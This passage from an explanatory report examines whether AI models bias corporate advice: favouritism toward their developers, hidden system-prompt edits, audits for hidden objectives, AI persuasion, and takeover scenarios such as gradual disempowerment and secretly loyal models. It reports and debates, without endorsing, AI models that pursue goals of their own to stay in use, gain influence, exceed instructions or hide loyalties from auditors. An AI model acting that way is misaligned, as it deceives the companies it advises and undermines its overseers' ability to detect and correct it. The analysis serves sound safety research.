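A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable about their own developer and entirely unfavourable about the others. The first four results are statistically very strong, and the last three are consistent with no favouritism. One story described a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. When the researchers asked Claude how they should change their dealings with Anthropic, it advised them to change nothing significant. That may have been reasonable advice for that story, so only a pattern across many answers can show bias.

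For each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least. This may mean that developers are reducing the problem, but Finke and Casper also suggest that newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested, or that the pattern is a coincidence.

Favouritism also seems to depend on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by 2035, while researchers varied which company a social media post tagged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimates whether or not the post tagged OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. A model that judges its developer's scandals leniently therefore may not exaggerate its developer's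 prospects.

Neither study tests whether a model recommends its developer's products over better ones, which is the question a board would care about most. Until someone tests this, a company choosing an AI supplier should avoid relying on a model made by one of the bidders.

### Where a lean could come from

A model can pick up a bias from its training text. News articles and company announcements often connect AI with growth, so a model could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Trabelsi and colleagues consider this a possible cause of the bias they found. They also suggest that models may favour AI because developers tell them they are AI assistants, or because human raters prefer ambitious answers. They did not test these explanations.

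Bias in the advice can also come from the vendor. A developer could train a model to favour the developer's products or add a hidden instruction to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. Finke and Casper report that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt meant to exclude sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That case concerned politics, but it shows how one short instruction can change the answers many users receive. A vendor could also bias a model by accident, for example by training it on employees' internal messages, which may be unusually positive about the company.

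The third possible source is a goal of the model's own. A misaligned AI might protect its developer's reputation because this helps it stay in use, or recommend that companies hand more decisions to AI because this would give it more influence. One of Finke and Casper's three explanations is a version of this, but their results can't be used to distinguish it from deliberate or accidental choices by the developer.

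Comparing developers would help to separate these causes. If a bias comes from widely shared training text, it should appear in models from many companies, including companies that gain nothing from it. All 11 models in the salary test overrated AI jobs more than other jobs, which fits this explanation. But the developers of all 11 models sell or promote AI, so they share a commercial interest as well as much of their training text. A model's favouritism towards its own developer is harder to explain by shared text, because models trained on the same articles should favour the same companies.

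If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), researchers can test for a hidden instruction by running the model on their own computers without the vendor's system prompt. If the lean disappears, the instruction probably caused it. If the lean remains, it must come from the training, and researchers could learn from the developer's records and staff whether anyone intended it.

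Evidence that a model has its own goal would have to be more specific. Researchers could change which option helps the supposed goal while keeping the rest of the business case the same. If the model kept changing its advice to serve that goal, and did so less when it seemed to detect a test, a goal would become a more likely explanation. Even this would be inconclusive, because a vendor could have trained the model to behave that way.

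A model's hidden objective is much easier to find with access to the inside of the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Most companies that buy AI advice can also only question the model.

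### Has a model steered a company towards a goal of its own?

None of the known company cases documents such influence. Krafton's chief executive already wanted to avoid the earnout when he consulted ChatGPT, and no known decision in Kazakhstan has depended on SKAI's vote. The tests of favouritism measured how models answered researchers' questions, so they don't show that a model changed any company's strategy. Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. These incidents make it more plausible that a model could act against its users' wishes, but they did not involve advice on corporate strategy.

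The lack of a documented case of AI models steering companies is only weak reassurance, because executives' chats usually stay private and a slant in a model's advice could affect hundreds of decisions without anyone seeing more than one of them. But it also doesn't support the claim that models are already steering companies. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to show an effect across many decisions and rule out ordinary bias in the training text.

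### Neither the executives nor their reviewers correct the lean

Persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that people will reject biased advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

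The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI models probably had the advantage because they supplied more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes earlier research in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the individual, though results on tailoring conflict.

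The participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. A board could limit the length of AI-drafted papers, which might make them less persuasive and would make the claims easier to check.

Executives, though, have staff, more time and far more to lose than these participants, and they can ask for the evidence behind a claim. The researchers also told the AI models to persuade people, whereas an executive's chatbot normally has no such instruction. And the effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Such fading would limit the influence of AI advice on decisions that a company revisits every year, but not on an acquisition that the board approves within a week of reading the advice.

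Other professionals correct some bad advice. In the BCG experiment, most consultants given GPT-4 still solved the misleading case, though a smaller share than among those without it, so *k* may be well above zero even when a model is wrong.

Investors can also object to a strategy that several companies share. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together had spent about $45 billion more that quarter than their operations brought in. The fall is a serious objection to the idea that nobody will react when a whole industry moves in the same direction. However, it came after the four companies had already spent over $515 billion of the year's budget, and Alphabet's slower search business also contributed to it. Investors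 were reacting to the strategy's cost, which they can do without knowing whether AI advice influenced it.

### From the boardroom to the wider economy

A bias in AI advice could spread most directly through investment. If models overrate AI projects, companies that follow their advice will buy more AI services. That demand will give the four technology companies a sound commercial reason to build more data centres, even if their own executives never asked a model for advice. Other companies would struggle to tell how much of the demand came from AI's usefulness. This feedback is only a possibility, and the current boom in AI investment has many other explanations.

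Acquisitions can spread a bias in AI advice to companies that don't use that advice. If AI models recommend that several hospital-equipment makers buy AI diagnostics firms, those makers will bid up the price of such firms. Founders will notice and start more of them, especially if their own chatbots also rank AI first among startup ideas. A maker of reliable but unfashionable pumps may find it harder to attract a buyer or an investor.

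A company that used a model to set pay could offer too much for a job with "AI" in its title. If many companies did this, more people would train for those jobs, and models already recommend AI to nearly everyone who asks what to study. Pay should eventually fall as more candidates apply, which would correct some of the error, but students who had already spent three years on a degree couldn't easily change course.

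A model's bias could also affect procurement, the choice of suppliers. The model might favour its developer's products, or suppliers who use AI to write their bids. Trabelsi and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges tended to prefer text written by language models. A supplier with a better product but a bid written without AI could then lose the contract. Its obvious response would be to have a model write the next bid, which would make bids more alike without improving the products.

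Companies also influence the rules they work under. A model could help a company decide which laws to oppose, then draft letters to officials and arguments for voters. Persuasive AI would make this lobbying more effective, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer opponents. Lobbying deserves particular attention because, when it succeeds, it can weaken the regulators who might otherwise correct a harmful strategy.

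Handing more decisions to AI would strengthen all of these effects. If models recommend AI for most problems, they may also recommend it for forecasting, purchasing and choosing projects. Following that advice would raise *q* in the formula above, and cutting the staff who used to check the results would lower *k*. If *q* rose from 50% to 80% and *k* fell from 80% to 50%, the same lean would move about $29 billion instead of $7.3 billion.

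### Published arguments about AI and economic control

Researchers have described several ways people could lose control of the economy to AI. Most involve much more than biased advice to executives and depend on different assumptions.

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as reported profit, but not what those measures are supposed to represent, such as making customers better off. Companies look successful while people slowly lose the ability to direct them. In the second, which unlike the first requires a model to have a goal of its own, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because that earns them more responsibility, until a crisis causes many of them to fail at once.

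Economists have long studied what happens when people rely on agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and managers. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that this research gives no reason to expect the problems of relying on such agents to become catastrophic as the agents become more intelligent. This is a useful challenge because companies already manage experts whom their directors can't fully understand. But most of that research concerns human agents, whom employers can pay, sue or replace with a competitor who has different interests. These controls work less well if every available AI model has the same flaw.

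In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" scenario in which companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then let it direct staff, and eventually automated companies trade mostly with one another. No single system plans to take over, but together they expand production in ways that use up resources people need. By the time people understand this, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

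One objection is that shareholders and governments would notice and intervene long before that point. If each company's AI served its owners, the owners could also ask it whether the company was harming them. Critch's scenario is more convincing where no single owner can solve the problem, because an owner who slowed down alone would lose business to competitors, as happens to a company that cuts pollution when no law requires its competitors to do the same.

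*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people reasonably well partly because it needs them as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less money to spend and less power to strike or boycott, so companies would have less reason to serve them. Competition would push companies to hand over decisions on hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, and those that insisted on careful human oversight would fall behind. Richer AI-run companies could then lobby for rules that favoured them.

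This argument depends mainly on whether AI can replace most human work and whether competition forces companies to allow this. It could hold without a biased model or a small group of powerful executives, so proving that ChatGPT gives balanced strategy advice would not refute it, and evidence of biased advice would do little to support it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, and that the resulting conflicts could slow or reverse the process. He draws on a historian of military technology for the idea that people can choose whether to use the possibilities an invention creates.

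Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that economic pressure would also weaken the politics and culture people would need in order to resist. Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than their argument suggests, since shareholders, unions and voters have often changed how companies behave. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and people are less likely to organise against a change while it is making them richer. The paper he criticises includes a milder scenario in which people stay wealthy while losing influence over what the economy produces.

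*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that someone at an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to one person or a small group. If those models helped to build the next generation, they might pass the loyalty on. The paper is mainly about people seizing control of a state, but the same method could give one person hidden influence over many companies' strategies.

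Such a plan would be difficult to carry out. The person would have to hide it from colleagues and auditors, the loyalty would have to survive further training, and companies that used another developer's models would be unaffected. Finke and Casper also showed that outsiders can detect favouritism if they know whom to look for and ask enough questions. Loyalty that affected only rare, important decisions would be much harder to detect. If it biased one answer in 1,000, a test of 2,000 questions would produce about two biased answers, too few to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.
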